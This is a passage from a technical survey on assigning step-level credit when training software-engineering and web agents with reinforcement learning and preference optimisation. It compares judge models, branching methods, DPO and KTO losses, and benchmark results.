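Han and colleagues call their judge a process reward model, and their abstract describes feedback on intermediate steps. But during reinforcement learning, the judge uses a rubric to give the completed run a single score, s, and every step in that run receives the same advantage. A failed run receives a reward of (1 − γ)s and a successful one γ + (1 − γ)s, where γ is a constant between 1/2 and 1. A successful run therefore always receives a higher reward than a failed one, and runs with the same test result receive different rewards if their conduct scores differ.

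The judge has most influence when every run fails. If all eight attempts at the date bug fail, one with a score of 0.6 and seven with 0.2, GRPO gives the best failure an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38. γ makes no difference, because it shrinks the rewards and their standard deviation equally. The judge's scores alone determine the update, and the best failure gets a larger advantage than the 1.62 a successful run got in the earlier group.

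The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified solved by two Qwen3 models. Both kinds of reinforcement learning started from the same imitation-trained model.

| Training | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 37.8 | 59.2 |
| Then reinforcement learning on test results | 36.2 | 61.1 |
| Then reinforcement learning on test results and rubric | 38.9 | 63.5 |

The rubric added 2.7 and 2.4 points and cut the text per task by about a tenth, though the smaller model ended only 1.1 points above where it started. The gains are credible because SWE-TRACE also beat GRPO by similar margins in tests by Cui and colleagues and by Li and colleagues.

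At run time, the same judge does rate single actions, by scoring the unfinished run with each candidate action added to the end. The agent then executes the action with the best score. This raised the 30B model from 63.5% to 71.2% but the 4B model only from 38.9% to 40.7%. For the 30B model, it did slightly better than generating several complete runs in parallel, which reached 69.9% with about three times as many executions in the environment.

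The model being trained can act as its own judge. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the model compare pairs of its own runs that had the same task and the same test result. The model was shown the reference patch and the actions in each run, but not the reasoning behind them. It picked the better run and rated the preference as slight, clear or strong. A statistical model turned these comparisons into a ranking, which shifted the reward of a failed run by at most 0.15.

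With this adjustment, Qwen3-14B solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.1% after training on tests alone. Qwen3-32B solved 35.5%, compared with 34.4%. Random adjustments of the same size did not reproduce the gains, so the content of the judgements evidently mattered. However, the agent's habits hardly changed. For example, it viewed a related file before its first edit 74.8% of the time, compared with 73.3% without the adjustment.

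### Choosing actions for the model to imitate

Judges can also help before reinforcement learning starts, by deciding which actions go into the runs that a model imitates. Han and colleagues prepared SWE-TRACE's imitation data this way. At each step, a stronger model proposed several actions, and a checker with access to the hidden tests and the target of the repair tried them out. The checker rewarded progress on the tests, closeness to the relevant code and new information, and penalised length and repetition. Imitating the resulting runs instead of ordinary successful ones raised the 4B model from 33.6% to 37.8% and the 30B model from 56.4% to 59.2%. SWE-TRACE therefore does use feedback on single steps, but in its imitation data, and the gain there was at least as large as the rubric's gain in reinforcement learning.

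Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, used a rubric for the same purpose. Their judge, the general model Seed-1.6-thinking, sees the task, the history, the reference patch and several candidates. It scores each candidate from 0 to 4 on four equally weighted criteria:

- whether it follows a sensible workflow, including running tests and reproducing the bug
- how much useful information it is likely to produce
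- whether it builds on what the agent already knows
- whether it avoids errors and repetition

In one version, the agent proposes three or five actions, and the judge picks one before any of them runs. In the other, the agent runs three separate segments of five or seven steps from the same point, and the judge compares the segments and their results in pairs. Huang and colleagues expected segments to be easier to rank because a single action often makes little difference, but judging segments also gives the judge fewer chances to intervene. In both versions, a finished run enters the training data only if it passes the tests.

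They fine-tuned Seed-OSS-36B on 500 runs collected in each way. The model solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified before this training.

| How the training runs were chosen | % solved after training |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 36.6 |
| Tests, and best of 3 actions at each step | 39.3 |
| Tests, and best of 5 actions at each step | 42.6 |
| Tests, and best of 3 segments of 7 steps | 40.2 |
| Tests, and best of 3 segments of 5 steps | 40.5 |

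The judge's preferences also showed up in the trained model's behaviour. It ran tests in 87% to 90% of its runs, compared with 82% for the model trained on tests alone, and made fewer avoidable errors. But the comparison controls for the number of training runs and not for the compute used to collect them, and the judged runs required several candidates at every decision.

Huang and colleagues also started from a stronger version of the model that solved 48.0%, more than the judge's own 43%. Fine-tuning on runs selected by tests alone lowered this to 46.8%, while adding the judge raised it to 50.6%. A judge can apparently help an agent that is better at the task, at least when the judge has the reference patch. However, a judge that has seen the patch might steer the agent to file B before anything in the run points there, and imitating such a run would teach a model to guess without evidence.

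### One yes/no question per step

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, came closer to real step labels. Their method, DM-PRM, uses Jev 1.13 as the judge without training it. Jev 1.13 is a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities instead of text. It reads a log of the run, including whether it succeeded, and gives the probability that each step made progress towards completing the task. The instructions count searching a promising new place as progress, but not repeating an earlier step.

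If p is the probability of a yes, the credit for the step is

c = (p − mean) / max(SD, 0.1)

where the mean and standard deviation (SD) cover all steps of all runs on the same task. DM-PRM multiplies c by a weight and adds it to the ordinary advantage. Suppose the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.2, and that the judge gives 0.7 to a useful search in a failed run and 0.2 to reading an irrelevant file. With a weight of 1, the search goes from GRPO's −0.54 to +1.46 and the useless read goes to −1.04. SWE-MILE's step credits changed advantages by about a tenth of a point, so here the judge has far more power over the update.

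Fan and colleagues tested DM-PRM with Qwen2.5-1.5B in ALFWorld and WebShop, but not on code. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 66.1 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0 | 75.9 |

Much of the benefit came early in training. For 9 of 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of 16 WebShop tasks, all eight runs in the first round failed, but the judge could still tell useful steps from useless ones. Its answers cost less than $20 per ALFWorld training run. Judging coding runs would cost more, because household logs are short and Fan and colleagues cut each observation to 400 characters, which is too few for most source files and test logs.

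When Fan and colleagues replaced the judge with a crude rule, the agent did worse than with plain GRPO. The rule rewarded every valid action that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier step. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, and after 60 rounds it completed 11.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% with the judge.

A judging model's scores can mislead training even when each score is sensible. An untrained WebShop agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases scored 0.08 on average, compared with 0.46 for searches and 0.20 for all steps. Buying looked bad relative to the overall average, and the agent learned to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing each action only with others of the same kind, such as purchases with purchases. A weak coding agent could similarly learn to read more files and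 make fewer edits if most of its edits are wrong while most of its file reads are harmless.

### Silent errors and useful mistakes

A judge that reads only the log can miss errors that leave no trace there. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, examined this problem in data analysis, where an agent writes code to answer questions about files. In one run, the agent reported that it had drawn a risk zone on a map and saved the image. The code had run without an error and the judge marked the step correct, but the zone was missing. Qiu and colleagues call this a silent error.

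Existing judges also made the opposite mistake, often giving low scores to steps that failed but gave the agent useful information, even in runs that ended with the right answer. For example, an agent that guesses a column name and gets an error message has learned something about the file and can correct itself.

The date example contains both situations. The edit in step 4 looks reasonable and raises no error, but it changes the date format that B relies on. Step 5 ends in a test failure, but the failure shows the agent what to fix next. A judge that bases its scores on error messages would reward the edit and penalize the test run.

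Because of these mistakes, ready-made judges selected correct answers less often than a simple vote did. Qiu and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen3-235B answer each question in the DABStep benchmark 16 times. Taking the most common answer was right 38.0% of the time. Three general step judges with 14 to 72 billion parameters, each used separately to select an answer, were right only 29.1% to 34.2% of the time.

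The study's own judge, DataPRM, has four billion parameters and can write and run code to check a step. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for a mistake the agent can correct and 0 for one it cannot. Selection was right 38.9% of the time with a version that could neither run code nor give half marks, 39.8% with one that could run code but not give half marks, and 40.9% with the full DataPRM. Each feature added only about a point, so the study is stronger evidence against general judges than for these two features.

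Qiu and colleagues also used DataPRM to train a seven-billion-parameter agent, which did better on two data-analysis benchmarks than one trained on outcomes alone. The reward gave equal weight to the final result and the average step score. Averaging discards information about which steps were good, so every step in a run still received the same advantage.

Running code also makes judging slower. DataPRM normally rebuilds the agent's workspace by rerunning all the agent's earlier code. *AdaPRA* (2026) tested DataPRM on agents that spend hours training models. It calls rerunning their code infeasible and instead lets the judge read the agent's live workspace. For a coding agent, the judge could use a saved copy of the repository instead.

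### Selecting runs and guiding training

The usual test of a judge is to have it pick one of several finished runs and count how many picks are correct. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found in *SWE-RM* that this test is a poor predictor of how well a judge will work as a training reward. Their judges read a whole run and its patch and answer whether the agent resolved the issue. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Two of these judges, A and B, improved an agent's results by 4.7 and 4.5 points when they selected its runs. When used as a training reward, A produced steady progress, but B made training unstable and it eventually collapsed.

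Selecting the best of several runs tests only the judge's highest score. Suppose a judge gives 0.95 to a successful run, 0.90 and 0.85 to two failures, and 0.10 to another success. The selected run is a success. But if training used these scores as rewards, with their average of 0.70 as the baseline, it would reinforce both failures and discourage the second success.

Shum and colleagues therefore added two tests. One is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. In the example, two of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. Judge A's AUC was 0.095 higher than judge B's.

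The other test is calibration, which asks whether scores match success rates. Shum and colleagues sorted runs into ten bins by score and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of runs in bin) × |success rate in bin − average score in bin|

If the runs that score about 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, that bin has a gap of 0.3. Judge B's calibration error was about three times judge A's.

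The collapse shows that selection is not a sufficient test. It does not show which weakness was responsible, because the judges also learned from different mixtures of runs. Neither calibration nor AUC exactly measures how well a judge will work in group-based training. If a judge scores every run 0.2 too high, its calibration suffers, but subtracting the group's average removes the error. A judge can also raise its AUC by recognising easy tasks, because Shum and colleagues calculated the AUC over runs from all 500 tasks together, but this does not help it compare runs on the same task.

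The final judge, SWE-RM, was trained on about 100,000 runs labelled by tests. On runs by Qwen3-Coder-Max, it had an AUC of 0.768 and a calibration error of 0.047. Using it to pick the best of 32 runs raised that model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 74.6%. Part of its strength is that it can process long runs. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it could have scored only 12.5% of the runs, compared with 99.5% at 128,000.

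As a training reward, SWE-RM helped most when combined with tests. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 54.8% with SWE-RM and tests together and 51.8% with tests alone. With SWE-RM alone, the model improved faster at first but had weaker results later. On SWE-bench Live, the model solved 22.4% of tasks after training with both, 20.0% with tests alone and 12.0% with a poorly calibrated judge, so a bad judge can lower results by more than a good one raises them.

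SWE-RM gives one verdict per run, which can be checked against test results. Test results don't provide the correct answers for single steps, but reruns can. ProVer used reruns to check its judge, and on the search task more than a third of the judge's picks showed no benefit.

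## Choosing the better branch and training on the choice

Reruns and judges give a step a score, and training scales the model's update by that score. A trainer can also work without scores by saving the repository partway through a run, letting the agent continue from there in more than one way, and training the model to prefer the continuation, or branch, that worked. Comparing two branches is often easier than scoring them, because the trainer only needs to know which is better, and a hard bug makes the task equally difficult for both.

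### One pair from step 4

A branching point is useful if the agent sometimes succeeds from there and sometimes fails. If its chance of success is p, then n branches include at least one success and one failure with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.3, the probability is 42% with two branches, 75% with four and 94% with eight. Researchers have branched at random points, near the end of the run, at the boundaries of subtasks and wherever a judge suspects a mistake.

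In the date example, suppose the trainer saves the sandbox just before step 4, when the agent has read A and an irrelevant file, and draws three branches:

| Branch | Action at step 4 | What follows | Tests | Steps in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half-right edit to A | Submits | Fail | 5 |
| 2 | Half-right edit to A | Runs tests, reads B, edits B, submits | Pass | 8 |
| 3 | Searches for code that uses the parser | Reads B, edits both files at once, submits | Pass | 7 |

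Branches 1 and 3 give a preference pair for step 4. The situation is the bug report and the first three steps, the preferred action is the search, and the rejected action is the half-right edit. Branches 1 and 2 also differ in outcome, but they begin with the same edit, so they can only be used to compare what the agent did afterwards.

Branches 2 and 3 tie on the final tests. A step score could break the tie, but SWE-MILE's immediate reward would favour the half-right edit, which gains 0.08, over the search, which gains nothing. Counting steps would favour branch 3, which is shorter partly because the agent never ran the tests. It is often safest to discard the tied pair.

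Branch 2 also shows that the label on the pair is uncertain, since the rejected edit can lead to success. The earlier table of invented values put the chance of success after this edit at 0.35. If the chance after the search is 0.60, running one branch from each gives a tie 47% of the time, favours the search 39% and favours the edit 14%. Once the trainer drops the ties, 74% of the remaining pairs are in the right order.

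### From comparisons to a loss

The Bradley–Terry model is a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each option a strength r and sets the probability that option w beats option l at

P(w beats l) = σ(r_w − r_l)

where σ is the logistic function. SWE-TRACE's judge learned from pairs of runs with the same formula. It fits branches well, because when outcomes are independent and ties are dropped, it holds exactly with r equal to the log-odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)). Here the log-odds are 0.41 for the search and −0.62 for the edit, and σ(1.02) = 0.74.

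Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this model to train a policy on pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from a reward with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Da, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-RLVR*, write it as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here x is the situation, y is the response, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy with the highest average R is

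π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both responses to one situation, so it cancels. The loss for a pair is then

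L = −log σ(m)

m = β log [ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ]

The margin m measures how far training has moved the policy towards the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The cancellation is also why both branches must start from the same state.

Each update moves the parameters along

β × σ(−m) × ( ∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x) )

Suppose that at step 4 the model chooses the half-right edit with probability 0.60, the search with 0.10 and something else with 0.30, and that β = 0.5. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so the margin m is 0, the loss is 0.693 and the weight β × σ(−m) is 0.25. For simplicity, let training adjust one raw score (logit) per action, with a learning rate of 1. The update adds 0.25 to the search's score and subtracts 0.25 from the edit's. The new probabilities are 0.143 for the search, 0.522 for the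 edit and 0.335 for everything else. The margin is now 0.25, the loss is 0.576 and the weight for the next update is 0.22.

The actions in the third category became more likely although no branch tested them. Since the loss depends only on the difference between the preferred and rejected actions, training can even make the preferred action less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls further.

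### Pairs of several steps

If a branch has many steps, y contains both the agent's actions and the environment's replies. The probability of the branch is a product of factors for each. The environment's factors are the same under π and π_ref, so they cancel in the ratio, and the margin becomes a difference of two sums over actions:

m = β Σ log [ π(aₜ | hₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | hₜ) ] over the preferred branch − the same sum over the rejected branch

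The training code has to mask the environment's output, leaving those tokens out of the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its context, including the lines of a test log, so without the mask, training would teach it to predict the logs of successful branches and mispredict the logs of failed ones. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes the loss only on the agent's reasoning and actions.

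Comparing long branches brings back the problem of flat credit, because training reinforces every action in the preferred branch equally and discourages every action in the rejected branch equally. Only the updates for actions the branches share before they diverge cancel out.

### Good and bad labels without pairs

DPO can't use a task on which all attempts fail. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only examples marked good or bad. In the notation of *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), the reward of an example is again the log ratio r = log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ], and the loss is

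- λ_D × ( 1 − σ(β(r − z)) ) for a good example
- λ_U × ( 1 − σ(β(z − r)) ) for a bad one

The reference point z measures how far the policy as a whole has drifted from the original model. Training raises good examples above z and pushes bad ones below it, and the two λ weights can compensate for a shortage of either kind. The method is named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory treats gains and losses differently.

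KTO and DPO respond differently to doubtful labels. KTO weights each example's gradient by λ × β × σ × (1 − σ), which is largest when the example is at the reference point and shrinks as it moves away in either direction. DPO gives the most weight to pairs where the model's ranking most strongly contradicts the label, and some of those pairs are mislabeled.

KTO can learn from eight failed attempts at a bug where DPO learns nothing. But KTO no longer compares steps taken in the same situation. A clumsy step on an easy bug may get a better label than a sensible step on a hard one, because the label depends on whether the run succeeded.

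*Bathys* (2026) compares the DPO and KTO losses on web-search agents. KTO produced the better and more stable model from the same source data, but it trained on single labelled runs while DPO trained on pairs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

### Preference training on repositories

Much of the work on preference training for code concerns single programs. Earlier methods compare whole programs, blocks of code or the tokens most likely to contain an error. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) treats each function as a step, because functions can be tested separately, and labels each one good or bad instead of comparing them in pairs.

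Da and colleagues applied DPO to fixing bugs in repositories, using pairs of whole runs from 817 tasks. Their agent followed two fixed stages from Agentless, finding the relevant code and repairing it. When an attempt failed the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote hints, such as a plan, an explanation of the error or the location of the fault, and the agent tried again. Each pair had a successful attempt as the preferred run and a failed attempt made without hints as the rejected one. They first trained the model to imitate a fifth of the successful runs, then trained it on all the pairs with DPO. Training the largest model took ten hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

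On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct improved from 9.4% to 22.4%. Imitating successful runs without DPO reached 20.8%, so the preference stage accounts for at most a small part of the gain. The 1.6-point difference is eight tasks out of 500, well within the reported standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Without the hints, the full procedure reached 19.8%. The hints helped by producing successes on tasks that the agent could not solve alone, but the stored pair contains only the original bug report. The model therefore learns to prefer actions whose justification may have been in the missing hint.

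In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) obtained a larger gain with Span-KTO, a form of KTO. Annotators labeled each of a coding agent's responses as positive, negative or neutral according to the user's feedback, where a response means everything the agent did between one user request and the next. Positive and negative responses go into the KTO loss, and the model is trained to imitate neutral ones. A response can contain many steps, so the method identifies which response in a conversation contains a mistake but not which step within it.

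A Qwen model trained this way solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for one that imitated all the responses equally. On an internal benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. The Qwen Team also tried giving negative responses less weight during imitation. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, a weight of 0.8 raised the score from 41.8% to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1% and dropping the negative responses lowered it to 37.2%. Negative responses evidently contain a lot of competent work, which the model can't learn from if the trainer discards them.

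Span-KTO also changed how the agent behaved on tasks it failed to solve. On those tasks, a judging model's scores improved by 34.5% for efficiency and 26.5% for communication. On solved tasks, no category improved by more than 6.8%.

Neither experiment compared alternative actions from a saved repository state. The replay experiment described earlier came closer. In that experiment, Qwen3-14B did better when CRR adjusted the credit of the original step than when the model trained on the winning branch. Preference training can also make an agent's attempts more alike. EntroPO, another preference method for coding agents, is designed to prevent this.

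### Whole runs, single steps and groups of actions

Gao and colleagues compared pairs of different sizes on household tasks (ALFWorld), web shopping (WebShop) and database queries (InterCode-SQL). Their method, Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), begins with an agent that has imitated runs by GPT-4o. It then builds three kinds of pair:

- For whole runs, GPT-4o's run is the preferred one if it got a higher reward than the agent's own.
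- For steps, the agent takes over at some point in GPT-4o's run and finishes the task. The pair compares the two continuations from that point to the end, so it isolates where they diverge but not the effect of a single action.
- For groups, GPT-4o divides its run into subtasks. The agent starts from the beginning of one subtask and takes the same number of actions, and the pair compares the two short sequences.

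HPL estimates the value of each group by having the agent finish the task five times from the point where the group ends. It uses the difference in value between the two groups in a pair to judge how hard they are to tell apart. Training begins with short groups and large differences, then adds longer groups and closer comparisons. The full loss combines an ordinary imitation loss with DPO terms for all three kinds of pair.

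The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three training runs. ETO and IPR are earlier methods; ETO relies on pairs of agent runs and IPR on pairs of steps.

| Training | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop | InterCode-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 73.6 | 31.8 | 65.2 |
| Pairs of whole runs (ETO) | 77.9 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Pairs from single steps (IPR) | 78.1 | 33.7 | 67.2 |
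| All three kinds (HPL) | 84.1 | 35.2 | 68.5 |

Moving from runs to steps made almost no difference. Adding groups helped, and removing the group pairs from HPL hurt results more than removing either of the other kinds of pairs. But much of HPL's lead comes from the order of training. When Gao and colleagues mixed all the group pairs from the start, the 7B model's average over all the measures fell from 67.8 to 65.3, compared with 63.8 for IPR. Dividing runs at meaningful boundaries mattered less. Cutting them into blocks of three actions gave an average of 66.3, one point below GPT-4o's divisions.

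The gain over IPR was smallest, at 1.3 points, on the database task, which is the closest of the three to programming. On a repository, HPL would need strong runs to divide into groups, a saved sandbox at every group boundary and ten reruns for each pair of groups. Requiring both groups in a pair to have the same length would also make some workable approaches look like failures. An expert might repair the parser with one edit, while the agent needs an edit, a test and a correction but would be stopped after one action.

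### Keeping only the alternatives that work

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, look for single decisions that could have rescued a failed run. Their method, CSO, has four stages:

1. The agent attempts many tasks, and CSO keeps the failures.
2. At each step of a failed run, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternative actions. The same model, with a rubric, scores these and the agent's own action from 0 to 1. CSO selects a step if the agent's action scores below 0.45 and an alternative above 0.65.
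3. CSO executes each high-scoring alternative and lets the agent itself finish the task.
4. If the agent succeeds, the alternative becomes the preferred action and the agent's original action the rejected one. DPO then trains on these two actions alone, with the history before them as the situation.

In the date example, CSO could start from the run that read both files, edited A and submitted. The stronger model might propose running the tests instead of submitting. If the agent then notices the failure and repairs B, CSO stores a pair that prefers testing to submitting at that point. The search that found both files gets no penalty. Because the agent has to finish the run itself, CSO also rejects alternatives that only the stronger model could complete.

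The experiments involved web research. The agent was CK-Pro-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that had already imitated successful runs, and the benchmarks were 103 text questions from GAIA and 100 from XBench-DeepSearch. The table gives the percentage answered correctly:

| Training | GAIA | XBench |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 35.9 | 23 |
| Pairs of whole runs (ETO) | 38.9 | 22 |
| Pairs at every step, ranked by the judge | 38.9 | 25 |
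| IPR | 44.6 | 24 |
| CSO | 49.5 | 29 |

The benchmarks have so few questions that CSO's lead over the next best method amounts to about five questions on GAIA and four on XBench. The ablations are more informative. When Li and colleagues trusted the judge and skipped the check in stage 3, they got 4,126 pairs and a GAIA score of 43.6%. Checking the outcomes left 671 pairs and raised the score to 49.5%. Checking outcomes without using the judge to select steps gave 1,967 pairs and 48.5%, so the judge mainly reduces the number of reruns. Proposing three alternatives per step instead of five lowered the score to 46.6%, and proposing seven did no better than five.

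Part of CSO's gain comes from imitating a stronger model. When the preferred actions came from the agent itself instead of Claude, the GAIA score was 42.7%. This limits what CSO can do for an agent with no stronger model to learn from.

"Verified" is also too strong a word for what one successful rerun can establish. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of success from some state whatever it does next. If all five alternatives score well enough to be tested, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds by luck. CSO would then store a pair in which neither action is better, because it does not rerun the original action for comparison.

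A coding version of CSO could check outcomes with the hidden tests, which are more dependable than the language model that graded the research answers. Labelling would take more compute, though. CSO used only 19% more tokens for labelling than a judge that scored every step, but its runs averaged 1,381 tokens. A coding run is usually many times longer, and each rerun needs a restored sandbox.

### Branching near the end

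An agent can often recover from a poor state. In *BranPO*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) cut web-search runs just before the final answer and let the agent continue 32 times from each cut. The share of questions answered correctly at least once was 10% to 25% higher than with a single try. They conclude that a trainer should compare what the agent does from a state instead of grading the state.

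BranPO therefore branches from the last step and moves backwards if necessary. For a failed run on a hard task, it goes back as many as three steps and generates up to two new endings at each, stopping when one succeeds. For a successful run, it looks for an ending that fails. It discards every new ending with the same outcome as the original, so each training pair has one success and one failure.

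The shared opening receives the average reward of its endings, and BranPO compares this with the openings of the other runs in the group. Each ending receives its own reward, compared with all the other endings. Take the eight attempts at the date bug, two of them successful, and suppose BranPO finds a successful ending for the run that submitted too early. With GRPO's scaling, the steps of that run change as follows:

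| Part of the run | GRPO | BranPO |
|---|---|---|
| Opening: search, read A, read B, edit A | −0.54 | +0.41 |
| Original ending: submit | −0.54 | −0.67 |
| New ending: run tests, edit B, submit | Not sampled | +1.33 |

The search that found both files now gets positive credit. The update raises the probability of the successful ending and lowers that of the failed one. DPO does the same, but here both endings come from the current policy and the reward sets the size of the update.

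Zhao and colleagues prove that the average reward of several endings is an unbiased estimate of an opening's value, but only if the trainer keeps them all. BranPO's filter does not. Once it finds one successful and one failed ending, the opening's estimated value is 0.5, whether the agent succeeds from there half the time or one time in twenty.

With Qwen2.5-7B, BranPO answered 42.2% of questions exactly right across four sets of search questions, compared with 38.9% for the best earlier method. In ALFWorld, it completed 93.6% of the household tasks, compared with 90.8% for GiGPO and 77.6% for GRPO. Each update took about as long as with GRPO (429 seconds against 439) because a shorter training phase offset the extra time for branching. In a smaller comparison on three question sets, allowing up to two endings at the last step alone did no better than GRPO, while allowing up to four raised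 the average from 50.7 to 53.1.

BranPO also stops rewarding unnecessary steps. If a correct run is longer than the average correct run, the method tries to finish it sooner from the second-to-last response. If a shorter ending works, the extra step no longer receives credit. This discourages pointless queries on search questions, but on a repository it would classify a final test run as redundant whenever the code was already correct, even though the agent could not have known that without testing.

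Late branching suits coding failures such as a premature submission or an untested edit. It would do little for an agent that chose the wrong file at step 10 of 100 and spent the rest of the run on it. Zhao and colleagues divided each 50-step household run into four segments and branched between them. That arrangement would also be more plausible for code.

### Trees and their link to DPO

Tree-GRPO, the method in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025), first generates a few complete runs for each task. It then picks random steps in each run and generates a new ending from each, turning the run into a tree. A branch starts halfway through on average, so it requires generating about half a run. Two complete runs with two branches each therefore require about as much generation as four complete runs but yield six outcomes.

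Tree-GRPO gives every run in a tree a GRPO advantage relative to the others in that tree. Differences between steps appear because branches share their openings. Suppose the successful eight-step run has two failed branches, one leaving after step 2 and the other after step 4. The successful run gets 1.15 and each failure −0.58. Ignoring differences in length, the pushes add up like this:

| Steps of the successful run | Runs that contain them | Total push |
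|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | All three | 0 |
| 3–4 | The success and one failure | +0.58 |
| 5–8 | The success only | +1.15 |

Credit now varies within the run, even though the tests were the only source of reward. It is still crude, since reading the irrelevant file in step 3 gets +0.58. Small trees also give noisy baselines. When Ji and colleagues compared runs only within trees of three runs each, training collapsed. Tree-GRPO therefore adds a second advantage, which compares each run with all the runs on the task.

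Ji and colleagues argue that the comparison within a tree is equivalent to step-level DPO. They assume that only two continuations are possible from a branching point, one that succeeds with probability p_w and one that fails with probability p_l = 1 − p_w. The expected reward is then p_w. Since the two probabilities sum to 1, any increase in one is a decrease in the other, and the gradient of p_w can be written as

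p_w × p_l × ( ∇log p_w − ∇log p_l )

The DPO gradient contains the same bracketed term with a different weight. At p_w = 0.05, the weight is 0.05 for Tree-GRPO and 0.95 for DPO as Ji and colleagues write it, with β = 1 and no reference model. At p_w = 0.95, both weights are about 0.05. DPO's gradient is therefore much larger than Tree-GRPO's when success is rare, provided the trainer has found a success to put in the pair.

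The result shows that the two methods push in the same direction in a simplified case, but not that they train the same policy. A bug usually has many successful continuations and far more failed ones. A DPO pair raises the probability of one success relative to one failure, while the gradient of the success rate favours every successful continuation in proportion to its probability.

The evidence for Tree-GRPO comes from answering questions with a search engine. With about four runs per question, it raised the average on multi-step questions from 31.8% to 36.8% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 41.8% to 45.3% for the 14B model, but by only 1.4 points for the 7B model. Zhao and colleagues did not reproduce the advantage on a harder set of search questions, where Tree-GRPO scored 52.5 against GRPO's 52.8 with Qwen2.5-7B, and 53.4 against GRPO's 57.2 with Qwen3-4B. To use random branching on repositories,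 a trainer would need to be able to restore the sandbox to its state after any step.

### Recovering step rewards from whole-run preferences

iStar, the method of Liu and colleagues, needs no branches. It takes pairs of complete runs on the same task, one better than the other, and trains a second language model π_φ on them with the multi-turn DPO loss. The reference is the latest version of the policy, π_old. Since the margin is a sum with one term for each action, iStar uses each term as the reward for that step:

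r(h, a) = β log [ π_φ(a | h) / π_old(a | h) ]

A step gets a positive reward if the second model assigns it a higher probability than the policy did. Suppose that after training on pairs from the date bug, π_φ assigns a probability of 0.20 to the search for code that uses the parser, while π_old assigns it 0.10. With the paper's β of 0.05, the reward for the search is 0.05 × log 2 ≈ 0.035. iStar standardises these rewards over all the steps in the group and adds the result to the advantage for the final outcome.

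The multi-turn version of the DPO derivation explains why this can measure progress. Let V(h) be the reward that the best policy can still expect from history h, after subtracting the penalty for drift. For that policy, β times the log ratio of an action equals V after the action minus V before it. If the only reward comes at the end and the environment is deterministic, these differences add up over a run to the final reward minus V at the start. Both runs begin with the same task, so the starting V cancels, leaving the Bradley–Terry model applied to the two final rewards.

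When a flaky test or a changing web page makes a run's result partly a matter of luck, the sum in the derivation no longer cancels cleanly. Most repository commands are predictable enough for this to be a minor problem. The derivation also uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the weaker run sometimes wins, but a run that passes the tests always beats one that fails them. No finite difference in reward fits such labels perfectly, so the size of the rewards depends partly on when training stops.

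Data is the larger obstacle. Each pair constrains only the sum of the step rewards, and its update raises the reward of every action in the successful run, including the useless ones. The second model can learn to distinguish useful steps from useless ones only if similar steps appear in many successes and failures, so iStar relies on that model's ability to generalise for credit assignment.

On WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 86.5% of tasks with iStar, 84.1% with GiGPO and 77.4% with RLOO alone. On VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, a related vision model reached 91.7% with iStar and 86.3% with RLOO. These figures are averages over three training runs. In a single-run test on WebShop, the success rate was 89.1% with rewards for whole steps and 82.0% with rewards for individual tokens.

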